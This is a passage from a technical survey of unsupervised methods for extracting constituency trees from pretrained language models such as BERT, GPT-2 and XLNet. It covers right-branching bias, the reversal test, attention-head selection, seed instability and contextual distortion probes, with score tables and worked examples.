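### Good on noun phrases, bad on verb phrases

Kim and colleagues tried the base and large versions of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet. The table gives F1 on the Penn Treebank test set, followed by the percentage of each type of phrase that the trees recover. The untrained XLNet in the table uses attention, but with hidden states it scores 19.6.

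| Trees | F1 | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Subordinate clauses | Prepositional phrases | Adverb phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.1 | 23 | 12 | 8 | 18 | 28 |
| Untrained XLNet, base | 20.1 | 25 | 14 | 11 | 19 | 26 |
| Right-branching | 39.4 | 24 | 71 | 68 | 42 | 38 |
| BERT, base | 32.4 | 42 | 28 | 28 | 31 | 63 |
| GPT-2, medium | 39.4 | 51 | 21 | 41 | 67 | 44 |
| XLNet, base | 40.1 | 56 | 26 | 35 | 38 | 68 |

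Training clearly matters, since it doubles XLNet's score. The comparison is slightly uneven because the untrained network's score is an average over distance measures, while the trained network's score comes from its best setting, but this difference is unlikely to explain the 20-point gain.

The result is much less impressive when compared with right-branching trees. Of the eight models, only XLNet-base beats them, by 0.7 points, and medium GPT-2 ties. Despite the similar scores, XLNet-base's trees are very different from right-branching ones. They recover more than twice as many noun phrases but little more than a third as many verb phrases, so the model cannot merely be imitating right-branching trees.

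The splitting rule probably explains part of it. Noun phrases and adverb phrases are often short, while verb phrases and subordinate clauses tend to be long, so they have more gaps where the rule can wrongly split them. Particular words help too. Kim and colleagues found that "two", "ago", "too" and "far" have attention patterns unlike their neighbours', which makes some adjective and adverb phrases easier to detect.

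On a second dataset, MNLI, all eight models scored below right-branching trees, which scored 51.9. The best model, medium GPT-2, scored 49.1, and XLNet-base scored 39.0. MNLI is the weaker test because its sentences are shorter, which favours simple baselines, and its reference trees come from an automatic parser.

### Adding a preference for right-branching trees

Since the trees miss so many long phrases that run to the end of the sentence, Kim and colleagues tried helping them. They added a term to each distance that is largest at the first gap and falls steadily to zero at the last:

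d̂<sub>i</sub> = d<sub>i</sub> + λ · mean(d) · (1 − (i − 1)/(m − 1))

Here *m* is the number of gaps and λ sets the strength of the preference. They used λ = 1.5.

If all four gaps in the example have the same distance, 0.4, the model provides no information about where to cut, so the term alone determines the tree. The term adds 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the distances become 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The cuts fall after "the", then "dog", then "chased", which gives the right-branching tree (the (dog (chased (a cat)))).

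When the distances differ across gaps, the tree depends on both the model's distances and the term. The term changes the original distances of 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to about 0.84, 1.33, 0.71 and 0.10, and the tree stays the same. It changes the faulty distances of 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.1 to about 1.03, 1.45, 1.28 and 0.10. The largest is now between "dog" and "chased", so the term has restored the verb phrase without any change in the model's own signal.

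On the Penn Treebank, the term raised XLNet-base from 40.1 to 48.3 and BERT-base from 32.4 to 42.3. With it, all eight models beat right-branching trees. XLNet improved on the phrase types that right-branching trees recover well. Its recall rose from 26% to 50% for verb phrases and from 35% to 62% for subordinate clauses, but fell from 56% to 53% for noun phrases.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models do not properly capture the right-branching nature of English, "at least when observed through the lens of our framework". The supervised comparison below shows why that qualification matters. The rise cannot be evidence that XLNet encodes more syntax than its score of 40.1 suggested, because the added information came from the researchers, who knew which way English trees branch and set λ by experiment. They say that other languages would need their own biases.

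XLNet still contributes something to the 48.3, since the combined trees score 8.9 points more than right-branching trees and find 53% of noun phrases instead of 24%. A proper measure of that contribution would compare XLNet with an untrained XLNet given the same term, but Kim and colleagues do not report that score.

On MNLI, the term can account for nearly all of the result. BERT-base with the term scored 52.7, against 51.9 for right-branching trees, and its recall was close to theirs on every type of phrase except noun phrases. It found 70% of verb phrases against their 75%, 64% of subordinate clauses against their 65%, and 30% of adverb phrases, the same as theirs. Without the term, BERT's trees had found 42% of adverb phrases. In the best-scoring setting, BERT's attention apparently seldom overrode the term.

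Kim and colleagues added the term and reported scores with and without it, whereas several earlier systems had a similar preference hidden in their parsing algorithms. Kim and colleagues describe their splitting rule as unbiased, though *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) tests extraction methods for such preferences by comparing a language with its reversed version.

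### What a supervised layer finds in the same model

A low score may mean that XLNet lacks the structure or that the distance measure misses it. To find out how much a better measure might recover, Kim and colleagues replaced f with a linear layer and trained it on the Penn Treebank's trees, leaving XLNet frozen. The loss compares every pair of gaps in a sentence:

loss = Σ<sub>i, j>i</sub> max( 0, 1 − sign(d<sub>i</sub><sup>gold</sup> − d<sub>j</sub><sup>gold</sup>) · (d<sub>i</sub> − d<sub>j</sub>) )

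If the treebank puts gap *i* higher in the tree than gap *j*, the loss for the pair is zero only when the layer makes d<sub>i</sub> at least 1 larger than d<sub>j</sub>. The layer therefore learns the order in which to split the sentence at its gaps. It takes hidden states as input because the length of attention distributions varies with the length of the sentence.

| Network | Distance measure | F1 | Noun phrases | Verb phrases |
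|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained XLNet | Fixed | 20.1 | 25 | 14 |
| Trained XLNet | Fixed | 40.1 | 56 | 26 |
| Untrained XLNet | Learned from gold trees | 41.2 | 58 | 29 |
| Trained XLNet | Learned from gold trees | 65.1 | 82 | 67 |

The 65.1 comes from layer 7. Even the worst layer, the first, reaches 58.0.

The learned measure recovers 67% of the verb phrases from XLNet. The labels alone cannot account for this, since the same layer recovers only 29% on the untrained network. XLNet's hidden states therefore contain a good deal of information about verb phrases that the fixed distances miss, so the rise from the right-branching term is better evidence about the probe than about XLNet.

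A supervised layer on a random network slightly outscores the unlabelled probe on a trained one. Random hidden states still differ from word to word, so the layer can learn from the treebank that, for instance, a phrase seldom ends in "the". Simple facts about individual words may therefore be enough for a score of about 40, and we cannot tell from XLNet's 40.1 alone whether it reflects anything deeper. The score is still evidence about the model, because Kim and colleagues never fitted XLNet's distances to trees.

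Kim and colleagues call the learned measure a "pseudo-optimum", and 65.1 is only a rough upper limit. A more flexible measure might score higher, though it could also learn more of the task from the labels. Methods of this kind can score at most 84.3 out of 100, because they always split a phrase in two, while linguists often put three or more words side by side under one node.

The system in *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) learns an explicit grammar from raw text and scores 64.6, or 68.1 when its training also uses paraphrases written by a language model. Distances from XLNet, a 2019 model, score far lower as a way of parsing English. But they were measured to learn what XLNet contains, and a grammar trained for parsing provides no evidence about that.

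### Choosing the layer and head

The fixed distances involve no training on trees, but Kim and colleagues used 1,700 annotated sentences to choose each model's layer, head and distance measure. They chose head 13 of layer 10 for medium GPT-2 and the average of layer 9 for BERT-base.

Zeng and Xiong measure the distance between two neighbouring stretches of a sentence by the average attention between their words, with less attention meaning more distance. Their score depends heavily on which attention heads they use. BERT's three best heads, chosen on annotated sentences, scored 50.9, while averaging all 144 heads gave 39.6, about the level of right-branching trees. Using a single annotated tree to pick the ten best heads was enough for a score above 49.

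This can be read in the model's favour. One labelled tree is hardly enough to teach English grammar, so the labels mostly help to locate heads that already track phrases, and those heads also do well on sentences that were not used to choose them. But without the labels, nothing identifies these heads as the ones that hold the model's phrase structure. Other heads yield other trees, and the researcher prefers one set of trees because it agrees with the treebank.

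Labels help even more when heads are combined. Kim, Li and Lee (2021), in *Multilingual Chart-based Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models*, replaced the top-down cuts, which look only at the two words beside each gap, with a search over all possible trees for the one with the lowest score. A phrase scores low if all its words have similar attention distributions. With the 20 best heads voting, XLNet-base reached 46.4 without any right-branching term. They acknowledge that choosing heads on annotated sentences makes it hard to call the method entirely unsupervised.

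Li and colleagues wanted to rank attention heads without using annotated sentences. They reasoned that a head that tracks phrases should produce a tree with a low score, so they could run the parser on unannotated sentences and rank the heads by score, lowest first. This simple ranking fails when every word attends to the same full stop, because all the attention distributions are then identical and every tree scores zero. A head with no information about phrases therefore ranks first.

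They made two corrections. The first subtracts the distance between the two halves of each phrase, so that a head gains by distinguishing them. That alone rewards the opposite extreme, a head in which each word attends only to itself or its neighbour and all the distributions differ. The second correction therefore multiplies the cost of each phrase by its share of the sentence's length, which gives long phrases more influence:

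cost(i, j) = (j − i + 1)/n · [ within(i, j) + min<sub>k</sub> ( cost(i, k) + cost(k+1, j) − between(i, k, j) ) ]

Here "within" measures how much the attention distributions differ inside the phrase from word *i* to word *j*, and "between" measures how much they differ across a cut after word *k*. Li and colleagues sort the heads by cost, keep those before the point where the cost rises most steeply (always at least 30 heads), and combine their trees.

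| Model | 20 heads chosen with labels | Heads ranked without labels | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 42.7 | 37.1 | 35.8 |
| RoBERTa, base | 45.0 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| XLNet, base | 46.4 | 42.7 | 42.4 |
| GPT-2 | 38.5 | 27.2 | 26.1 |
| Average of the six models other than GPT-2's | 44.7 | 39.8 | 38.0 |

Without labels, the six models score 4.9 points lower on average, almost level with right-branching trees. Three of them, including XLNet-base, still beat those trees. Ranking the heads adds only 1.8 points over using all of them together, and 0.3 for XLNet-base, so most of the unlabelled score comes from combining many heads. XLNet-base still finds a larger share of noun phrases (58%) than of verb phrases (31%) without labels, so its weakness on verb phrases is not a side effect of choosing heads with a treebank.

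GPT-2 loses 11.3 points, and Li and colleagues say their ranking fails because the model can use only earlier words. Most large language models since then have had the same restriction, so the successes with BERT and XLNet may not carry over to them.

Labels can also influence a method that otherwise doesn't use them. In *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, Kemal and Lieck (2026) trained many small networks from scratch on sentences from an artificial grammar and kept those whose trees agreed with one another. They used no gold trees in the training or the selection, but they disclose that they chose how many networks to keep after seeing results scored against gold trees.

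Shi and colleagues recommend comparing any method that uses labels with a parser trained on the same labels. Their supervised parser reached 52.5 with only 15 annotated sentences, plus extra training sentences made by swapping phrases between the trees. XLNet-base with the right-branching term reached 48.3, using 1,700 annotated sentences to choose its settings.

The method can also be tested on other languages, where knowledge of English word order should help little. Kim, Li and Lee used only English trees to choose attention heads in XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, and then parsed Korean. The top-down method scored 52.6, against 19.2 for right-branching trees and 18.5 for left-branching ones. Using Korean trees to choose the heads raised the score only to 55.9. Many of the best heads were the same across the nine languages they tried, which is hard to explain if the choice had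 merely fitted the conventions of one treebank.

Li and colleagues' unlabelled ranking of heads also transfers from English, and surprisingly, ranking on English worked better on average than ranking on the language to be parsed. Across four multilingual models and the eight languages other than English, heads ranked on English sentences averaged 34.3, while those ranked on sentences in the language to be parsed averaged 31.9. Li and colleagues suspect that the ranking's assumptions do not suit all languages equally well, at least as the treebanks annotate them.

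## Testing whether the extraction method prefers one tree shape

Kim and colleagues explicitly added a preference for right-branching trees, but a parsing algorithm can also have one that its designers haven't noticed. Branching bias is an extraction method's tendency to return trees that branch in one direction, regardless of the model's signals. English trees tend to branch right, so a method with a right-branching bias scores higher on English, and readers may attribute the gain to the model.

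### How the bias came to light

*A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) found a branching bias in a parser that several earlier papers had used on recurrent language models such as ON-LSTM, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running memory. Those papers assumed that a network forgets more when it starts a new large phrase, so they scored each word by how much the network forgot on reaching it. The parser split the sentence at the highest-scoring word, then did the same within each piece.

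Each score belongs to a single word, but a cut falls between two words, so the parser needs a rule for which piece the highest-scoring word joins. The usual rule puts it at the start of the right-hand piece. The word still has the highest score in that piece, so the next step separates it from everything that follows.

If the scores for the three words in "dogs chase cats" are random, each word is equally likely to have the highest. The parser returns (dogs (chase cats)) if "dogs" or "chase" scores highest, and ((dogs chase) cats) if "cats" does. Two thirds of the trees are therefore right-branching, although the scores contain no information. Dyer and colleagues show that in longer sentences, too, random scores make a group of words at the right end of the sentence twice as likely to become a phrase as a group of the same length at the left end.

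The rule also makes some trees impossible. In ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)), the right-hand piece starts with "grow", so the parser has to split off "grow" as a single word and can't form "grow branches". This is the only one of the 14 possible trees for five words that the parser cannot build. For ten words, it can build only 2,327 of the 4,862 possible trees.

To measure the bias, Dyer and colleagues simulated random scores. On the Penn Treebank test set, the usual rule gave an F1 of 19.9, compared with 18.3 when all trees were equally likely and 16.8 when the rule put the splitting word in the left-hand piece instead. On sentences of at most ten words, the figures were 37.5, 33.7 and 31.6.

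The choice of rule mattered much more with a real network. Dyer and colleagues trained a standard recurrent network, an LSTM, and measured how much it forgot at each word. With the usual rule, its trees scored 47.0, almost the same as the 47.7 reported for ON-LSTM, which has a memory designed to capture phrases. With the mirrored rule, they scored 33.8. Branching bias probably doesn't explain the whole 13-point drop, because the mirrored rule also cuts after the high-scoring word instead of before it, which is the wrong place if the network forgets old material as a new phrase begins.

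Dyer and colleagues proposed scoring the gaps between words instead of the words, so that no word has to be assigned to a side. They saw no obvious way to get such scores from an ordinary language model. The following year, Kim and colleagues published distances between neighbouring words, which are scores of this kind.

### Reversing the language

The analysis by Dyer and colleagues applies to one parser, but *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* introduced a control that works for any combination of model and extraction method. The control reverses the word order of every sentence in both the training text and the test set, and reverses the reference trees to match. "The dog chased a cat" becomes "cat a chased dog the", with the tree (((cat a) chased) (dog the)). This turns a right-branching language into a left-branching one with the same words and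 phrases.

The researchers then trained a second copy of each model on the reversed text, extracted trees from both copies in the same way, and subtracted the scores:

branching gap = F1 on the original language − F1 on the reversed language

An unbiased method should have a gap close to zero. On English, a positive gap indicates a bias toward right-branching trees, and a negative gap indicates a bias toward left-branching ones. The study applied the test to perturbed masking with its MART parser, to Kim and colleagues' distances without the right-branching term, and to a 2018 method by Mareček and Rosa for finding phrases in attention weights.

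| Method | Model | English | Reversed English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed masking, MART | BERT | 35.82 | 19.52 | +16.30 |
| Perturbed masking, MART | GPT-2 | 32.39 | 21.99 | +10.40 |
| Distance between neighbours | BERT | 24.93 | 25.23 | −0.30 |
| Distance between neighbours | GPT-2 | 31.09 | 36.29 | −5.20 |
| Phrases from attention | BERT | 27.81 | 29.60 | −1.79 |
| Phrases from attention | GPT-2 | 27.90 | 23.49 | +4.41 |

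Perturbed masking with BERT has the best score in the table on English (35.82) but the worst on reversed English. The distance method gives BERT a lower score on English (24.93) but almost the same score on reversed English, so its result is better evidence about BERT than the perturbed masking result.

In this study, right-branching trees score 35.82 on English, the same as BERT's trees. The two sets of trees are not always identical, because on reversed English right-branching trees fall to 10.40 while BERT's fall only to 19.52. But on English the score gives no reason to prefer BERT's trees to right-branching ones, which can be drawn without a model. On reversed English the equivalent baseline is left-branching trees, which by symmetry score 35.82, 16.3 points higher than BERT's.

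### Random numbers in place of the model

A gap could come from the parsing algorithm, the kind of signal it uses, or the language model. To test the algorithm alone, the study replaced the model's scores for English, Chinese and German with random numbers between −1 and 1 and averaged the results over ten runs. Each pair of figures below gives the result for the original language first and the reversed language second.

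| Trees | English | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART, random scores | 26.11 / 15.41 | 19.90 / 9.51 | 8.95 / 17.07 |
| Distance parser, random scores | 18.30 / 18.27 | 15.28 / 15.76 | 17.01 / 16.94 |
| Random trees | 18.31 / 18.37 | 15.33 / 15.03 | 16.99 / 16.98 |
| Right-branching | 35.82 / 10.40 | 19.77 / 8.11 | 7.99 / 16.54 |

When given random scores, Kim and colleagues' parser does no better than random trees on either English or reversed English, which supports their description of it as unbiased. MART, without any information about the sentence, scores 7.8 points higher than random trees on English and 3.0 points lower on reversed English.

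Results in the other two languages confirm that this bias is toward right-branching trees. German sentences in this treebank match left-branching trees better than right-branching ones, and MART's gap there is negative (−8.12), close to that of right-branching trees (−8.55). In Chinese, MART with random numbers scores 19.90 and right-branching trees score 19.77. Beating the right-branching baseline by a small margin therefore does not prove that a model contributed anything.

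MART's rule for splitting a sentence explains at least part of this. Wu and colleagues choose a word x<sub>k</sub> and build

( (x<sub>1</sub> … x<sub>k−1</sub>) (x<sub>k</sub> (x<sub>k+1</sub> … x<sub>T</sub>)) )

The parser always groups the splitting word with everything after it, as does the parser that Dyer and colleagues analysed. When the splitting word is "chased", this rule gives the correct tree, ((the dog) (chased (a cat))), and many English sentences have this shape. But the rule would group "chased" with "a cat" even if BERT's impacts linked "chased" more closely to "dog".

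The rule may not be the only cause of MART's bias. The older parser places the splitting word in the same way, but its gap on random scores was only +3.22, close to the 3.1 points between the two versions of the rule in Dyer and colleagues' simulation. MART's gap is more than three times as large. The older parser chooses the splitting word by the highest score, while MART compares averages over blocks of the impact matrix, so the extra bias probably comes from how MART chooses the word.

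### Why removing the bias cost only 0.9 points

Wu and colleagues had read the criticism of the older parser and deliberately built the same bias into MART to make the comparison with ON-LSTM and similar systems fair. Removing it lowered the score by only 0.9 points, so they concluded that their method was robust without it. That conclusion seems hard to reconcile with a gap of 16.30.

The two figures differ partly because the 0.9 measures only how much the preference raises the score on English. The gap also includes how much the preference lowers the score on reversed English, where it leads the parser to the wrong trees.

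The parser's preferences also affect the results more when the signal is weak. When the parser is given random numbers, its preferences alone determine the tree, and they add 7.8 points on English. A well-trained BERT gives the parser better information about where to split, so its preferences have less effect. Wu and colleagues used Google's BERT, which was trained on 3.3 billion tokens, whereas the reversal study trained its own models on a million lines of Wikipedia and the treebank's training sentences. The bias is therefore probably larger in the reversal study's BERT results than in Wu and colleagues' results.

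But if some of MART's bias comes from how it chooses the splitting word, changing where that word goes would not remove that part of the bias. The score without the preference could then still include points that come from the parser's bias rather than from BERT. Running the modified parser on random numbers, and on a BERT trained on reversed text, would show how much the remaining bias contributes. Without that test, the 0.9 shows only that one component of the parser matters little for English, not that the method is free of branching bias.

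### Bias in the signal itself

An unbiased parser can still return lopsided trees if its input is directional. *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* tested this by giving the distance parser random hidden states and attention weights. Random hidden states and random attention over the whole sentence, as in BERT, gave gaps below 0.3 points in all three languages. Random attention over earlier words only, as in GPT-2, gave a gap of +7.27 on English (20.44 against 13.17).

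The researchers suggest that attention spreads more thinly as the number of earlier words grows, so the largest differences between neighbours fall near the start of the sentence. Suppose each word in "the dog chased a cat" divides its attention equally among itself and the words before it. "The" puts all its weight on itself, "dog" puts a half on each of two words, "chased" puts a third on each of three, and so on. The Hellinger distances at the four gaps are then 0.54, 0.43, 0.37 and 0.32. Because the distances fall from left to right, the parser cuts after the first word, then after the second, and so on, which produces the right-branching tree. An attention head that tracks only position would therefore match the right-branching baseline exactly.

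This bias is unlikely to explain why medium GPT-2 tied with right-branching trees in the previous section. Its trees came from an attention head, so the bias could have affected them, but they found far fewer verb phrases than right-branching trees did.

The bias in random attention also does not predict the gap for a trained model. With the distance method, the reversal study's GPT-2 had a gap of −5.20, opposite in direction to that bias. When the study used only hidden states, which have no bias of their own, GPT-2's gap shrank to −2.24. An LSTM had a gap of +2.50, and BERT stayed at −0.30. The researchers suggest that the difference between GPT-2 and the LSTM may come from their architectures, though they also consider random noise.

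The model, signal and parser can have opposite effects, so a gap near zero may also result from two biases canceling out. The random-number tests guard against this by checking the parts separately, but they cannot show how the parts interact in a trained model.

The gap also cannot detect preferences that are the same in both directions. With random scores, Mareček and Rosa's parser scores 21.37 on English and 21.45 on reversed English. The gap is only −0.08, but both results are about three points above random trees. The researchers suspect that the parser favours balanced trees, which remain balanced when reversed. Comparing the random-score results with random trees can reveal such a preference.

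### How far the gaps can be trusted

The study used small corpora because training a model on reversed text takes a lot of compute. Its scores are lower than those in the original papers, partly because of the small corpora and partly because it computed F1 over the whole test set instead of averaging over sentences. Scores varied by about 1.5 points between GPT-2 models trained on ordinary English with different random seeds. BERT's gap of −0.30 is well within that range, and the −1.79 for phrases from attention is barely outside it. GPT-2's −2.24 and the LSTM's +2.50 are also too small to interpret with confidence, especially as each gap compares two separately trained models, but random variation of this size cannot explain the gap of +16.30.

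Reversed English is not a natural language either. It puts the object first and the subject last, an order few languages have, and every preposition follows its noun. This may hardly matter for BERT, which predicts a masked word from the words on both sides, so reversal leaves its task almost unchanged. Reversal does change GPT-2's task, because in English it predicts "dog" after "the", whereas in reversed English it predicts "the" after "dog", which is usually easier. A difference between GPT-2's results on the two versions may therefore reflect what the model learned from each, even if the extraction method is unbiased.

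More recent work supports this caution. In *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models on 192 artificial languages that shared one underlying grammar and differed only in word order. The models generally predicted the left-branching versions better. Placing relative clauses before the noun had the largest effect, lowering perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by four to seven points.

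The result was different for natural languages. In existing models of 68 languages, each trained on 5 MB of text, Arzt and colleagues found no difference in difficulty between subject-verb-object languages such as English and subject-object-verb languages such as Japanese. With 1,000 MB per language, the subject-verb-object languages were clearly easier, and text in the others took about 10% more bits to encode. They attribute the change to properties of the training data, such as its quality, rather than to word order itself.

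These experiments measure how well models predict words, and a language that is easy to predict may not have trees that are easy to recover. They still give reason to expect that left-to-right models treat the two directions differently, and that the difference depends on the amount and kind of text. GPT-2's negative gaps at one small scale may not hold for larger models.

### Different trees from the same training data

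Reversal changes the data but not the extraction method. Another check is to train two models on the same text, varying only random choices such as the starting weights, and extract trees from both with the same method. If the trees represent the grammar that a model acquires from its text, the two models' trees should be similar.

Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025) ran this check in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, using networks with a built-in component for producing trees. These networks learn to predict words and to assign a structure to each sentence without seeing any annotated trees. The researchers trained three copies of each of three designs on about 100 million tokens of English, changing only the random seed between copies of a design. The trees differed substantially between copies of every design.

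The table shows the percentage match between the trees from two of the designs and some trivial trees. GPST builds constituent trees, and StructFormer links each word to a head.

| Copy | GPST, left-branching | GPST, right-branching | StructFormer, head is previous word | StructFormer, head is next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 31.8 |
| 2 | 29.9 | 14.1 | 39.2 | 46.9 |
| 3 | 39.8 | 11.5 | 31.6 | 51.4 |

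The first copy of GPST produced trees that leaned slightly right, and the third produced trees that leaned clearly left, although both were trained on the same English text. The first copy of StructFormer usually chose the previous word as the head, and the third usually chose the next. A researcher with only one copy of either model could have drawn opposite conclusions about how the design analyses English, depending on which copy it was.

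An older experiment, in Yian Zhang's *Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons* (2020), found more agreement. Zhang trained ON-LSTM five times and compared the trees from its best layer. The average F1 between two copies was 65.7, against 24.8 for random trees, and it rose to 82.1 on sentences of at most ten words. Zhang calls the model's behaviour reasonably consistent. The copies also made some of the same mistakes. In 30 sampled subordinate clauses such as "before prices stabilize", each copy made its highest split just before the verb in 67% to 90% of cases, while the treebank never splits them there.

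Scores against the treebank can hide the remaining disagreement. The five ON-LSTMs averaged 46.4 with a standard deviation of only 1.8, yet roughly a third of the groups in one copy's trees were missing from another's. The five-word example shows how this can happen. The trees (the (dog (chased (a cat)))) and (((the dog) chased) (a cat)) each get two of the three reference groups right, so both score 67%, but the only group they share is "a cat".

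Arps and colleagues suggest that the instability may arise because the design or training process is too weak to find a stable structure, or because the text does not determine one. They also trained the networks on strings of nested brackets, where the correct structure is known and unambiguous. GPST's copies agreed closely on the brackets, which suggests that the design can produce a consistent structure when the data determine one. StructFormer's copies mostly disagreed even on brackets, so the ambiguity of English cannot explain its instability.

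Trees probed from a finished model such as BERT might be more stable than those from these networks' tree-building components. But most of the BERT and XLNet trees in the previous two sections came from a single released copy of each model, so their stability is unknown. If retraining changed the trees while the model's predictions remained equally good, the trees could not be the grammar that English text leads such a model to learn. They could still describe how that one copy works, much as two speakers might have slightly different grammars. Showing this would require evidence from the copy's own behaviour, because a structure that merely resulted from the extraction method or the random seed could also agree with a treebank.

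## Trees from phrases whose representation does not depend on context

Linguists have long used tests to decide whether a group of words is a constituent. In "They watched a film this afternoon", "a film" can be replaced by the pronoun "it", stand alone as an answer to "What did they watch?", and move to the front of the sentence. "Watched a" passes none of these tests. The tests work because a constituent is fairly self-contained. Its meaning depends mostly on its own words, and the rest of the sentence depends little on its inner details.

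If a language model's representation of a constituent depends little on context, its hidden states for "a film" should stay nearly the same when the surrounding words change, while those for "watched a", which is not a constituent, should change more. Two unsupervised probes use this idea to build trees. One changes the text, and the other blocks the model's attention to the words outside a phrase.

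### Three tests for every group of words

Li and Lu (2023), in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*, adapted the three tests for BERT and its relative RoBERTa. For each group of neighbouring words, such as "a film", the probe does the following:

1. It replaces the group with a single blank marker ("they watched BLANK this afternoon") and measures how far the hidden states of the other words move.
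2. It isolates the group by replacing everything before it with one blank marker and everything after it with another ("BLANK a film BLANK"). It then measures how far the hidden states of the group's own words move.
3. It moves the group to the front of the sentence and then to the end, with commas between the pieces ("a film, they watched, this afternoon"). It measures how far the hidden states move within each piece.

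Each measurement is a distortion, the average squared distance between the old and new hidden states of the words compared:

d(H, H̃) = (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> ‖h<sub>t</sub> − h̃<sub>t</sub>‖²

A group in the middle of a sentence gets eight such measurements, six from movement, and its score is their average. A low score suggests that the group is a constituent. Linguists who apply these tests ask whether the altered sentence is still grammatical, and Cao, Kitaev and Klein trained a classifier to make that judgement for their 2020 parser. Li and Lu instead measure only how much BERT's vectors change.

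### Why the scores need correcting for length

Like Kim, Li and Lee's parser, this parser searches all binary trees for the tree with the lowest total score. All binary trees for a sentence contain the same number of groups, so the totals are comparable. But longer groups generally have lower distortion whether or not they are constituents. Li and Lu think this is because the changes disturb less information in longer groups.

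They therefore compare each group only with groups of the same length in the same sentence. They divide its distortion by the square root of the sum of the squared distortions of all groups of that length:

d̂(i, j) = d(i, j) / √( Σ d(i′, j′)² ), summed over groups with j′ − i′ = j − i

The table gives invented distortions for "the dog chased a cat".

| Group | Distortion | Corrected for length |
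|---|---|---|
| the dog | 6 | 0.32 |
| dog chased | 12 | 0.63 |
| chased a | 12 | 0.63 |
| a cat | 6 | 0.32 |
| the dog chased | 8 | 0.67 |
| dog chased a | 8 | 0.67 |
| chased a cat | 4 | 0.33 |
| the dog chased a | 4 | 0.80 |
| dog chased a cat | 3 | 0.60 |

The linguists' tree contains "the dog", "chased a cat" and "a cat", with a total distortion of 16. The right-branching tree has "dog chased a cat" instead of "the dog" and totals 13, so without the correction the parser would choose it. With the correction, the linguists' tree totals 0.97 and the right-branching tree 1.25. More generally, without the correction the parser favours lopsided trees, because those contain the longest groups.

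The correction has a side effect in the other direction, which is to favor short groups simply because there are more of them. If every distortion in the sentence were the same, the corrected scores would be 0.50 for the four groups of two words, 0.58 for the three groups of three words and 0.71 for the two groups of four words. Because lower scores are better, the parser would prefer balanced trees. This preference treats left and right alike, so it is not a branching bias, but it could make the method miss some long phrases. Li and Lu did not run the parser on random distortions or on an untrained BERT, either of which would show how much the preference matters.

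### Better trees, but not better verb phrases

The table gives F1 on the Penn Treebank test set for the smaller BERT and the percentage of each type of phrase in the treebank that the trees recover.

| Trees | F1 | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching | 39.8 | 25 | 72 | 42 |
| Perturbed masking, MART | 42.1 | 45 | 47 | 51 |
| Substitution only | 25.4 | 29 | 19 | 35 |
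| Isolation only | 37.6 | 50 | 29 | 50 |
| Movement only | 40.6 | 47 | 38 | 57 |
| All three tests | 49.0 | 65 | 39 | 74 |

With all three tests, the method beats perturbed masking by 6.9 points, even though MART has a right-branching bias. It scores 48.2 with the larger BERT, and 46.7 and 48.8 with the two sizes of RoBERTa. With the smaller BERT, no single test beats right-branching trees by more than a point, so most of the gain comes from combining the tests. Adding the three scores works much better than taking only the lowest (41.6) or the highest (40.7).

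The trees recover only 39% of verb phrases, against 72% for right-branching trees. The movement test finds more verb phrases than either of the other tests, even though English verb phrases seldom move to the front of a sentence, so it does not seem to be the cause of the low score. Li and Lu suggest that noun, prepositional and adverb phrases do well because their meaning is usually independent of context. The meaning of a verb phrase may depend more on the rest of the sentence, particularly its subject. The preference for short groups could also lower the score, since many verb phrases are long. As with Kim and colleagues' distance method, a low score on verb phrases does not show that the model does not represent them.

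Li and Lu also applied their method to eight other languages, using multilingual BERT, and compared their trees with those of earlier methods that also leave the model unchanged. Their average F1 was 45.8, against 42.7 for the best earlier method, and they scored highest in six of the eight languages. F1 rose from 42.0 to 50.4 in Hebrew and from 39.3 to 46.3 in Swedish, but fell from 49.8 to 43.7 in Korean. French and Hebrew are especially useful tests because right-branching trees match almost nothing in their treebanks, and the method still scored 48.7 in French and 50.4 in Hebrew.

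The only setting to choose is which layer to use, and Li and Lu chose it by scoring trees for annotated development sentences. This is a mild form of indirect supervision because the smaller BERT has only 12 layers to choose from. The best layer was the tenth or eleventh for all eight languages.

### How much linguistics the tests put in

Contextual distortion uses tests that linguists devised to identify constituents, so it assumes much more than perturbed masking, which assumes only that related words affect each other's predictions. Li and Lu acknowledge that they use stronger prior knowledge, and describe their aim as making language models "think like linguists".

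This helps with identifiability, because perturbed masking mixes grammar with other kinds of association, whereas a group of words whose vectors change little under replacement, isolation and movement is much closer to what linguists mean by a constituent. When Li and Lu compared groups of equal length, constituents usually had lower distortion than other groups. This result was not guaranteed, since BERT's vectors might have changed as much for "watched a" as for "a film".

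However, the probe can find only the kind of structure it tests for. Some tree always scores lowest, even if the model organises the sentence in a way that has little to do with constituents. The 49.0 is therefore good evidence that BERT's hidden states change under the linguists' tests roughly as expected from the treebank, but weak evidence that BERT divides sentences into constituents.

The tests also do not suit every language equally. On German development sentences, leaving out the movement test raised F1 from 43.9 to 45.7. Li and Lu attribute this to word order mattering more to meaning in German than in English. That explanation is doubtful, because linguists generally regard German word order as freer.

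### Approximating a whole network with a tree

The second method addresses a more general question, whether a transformer, the attention-based design behind BERT and GPT, behaves almost like the neural networks that compute meaning strictly along a tree. Those networks combine the vectors for "a" and "cat" into a vector for "a cat", combine that with "chased", and so on up to the whole sentence. The vector for "a cat" therefore depends only on "a" and "cat". A transformer has no such restriction, but training might still lead it to behave almost as if it did.

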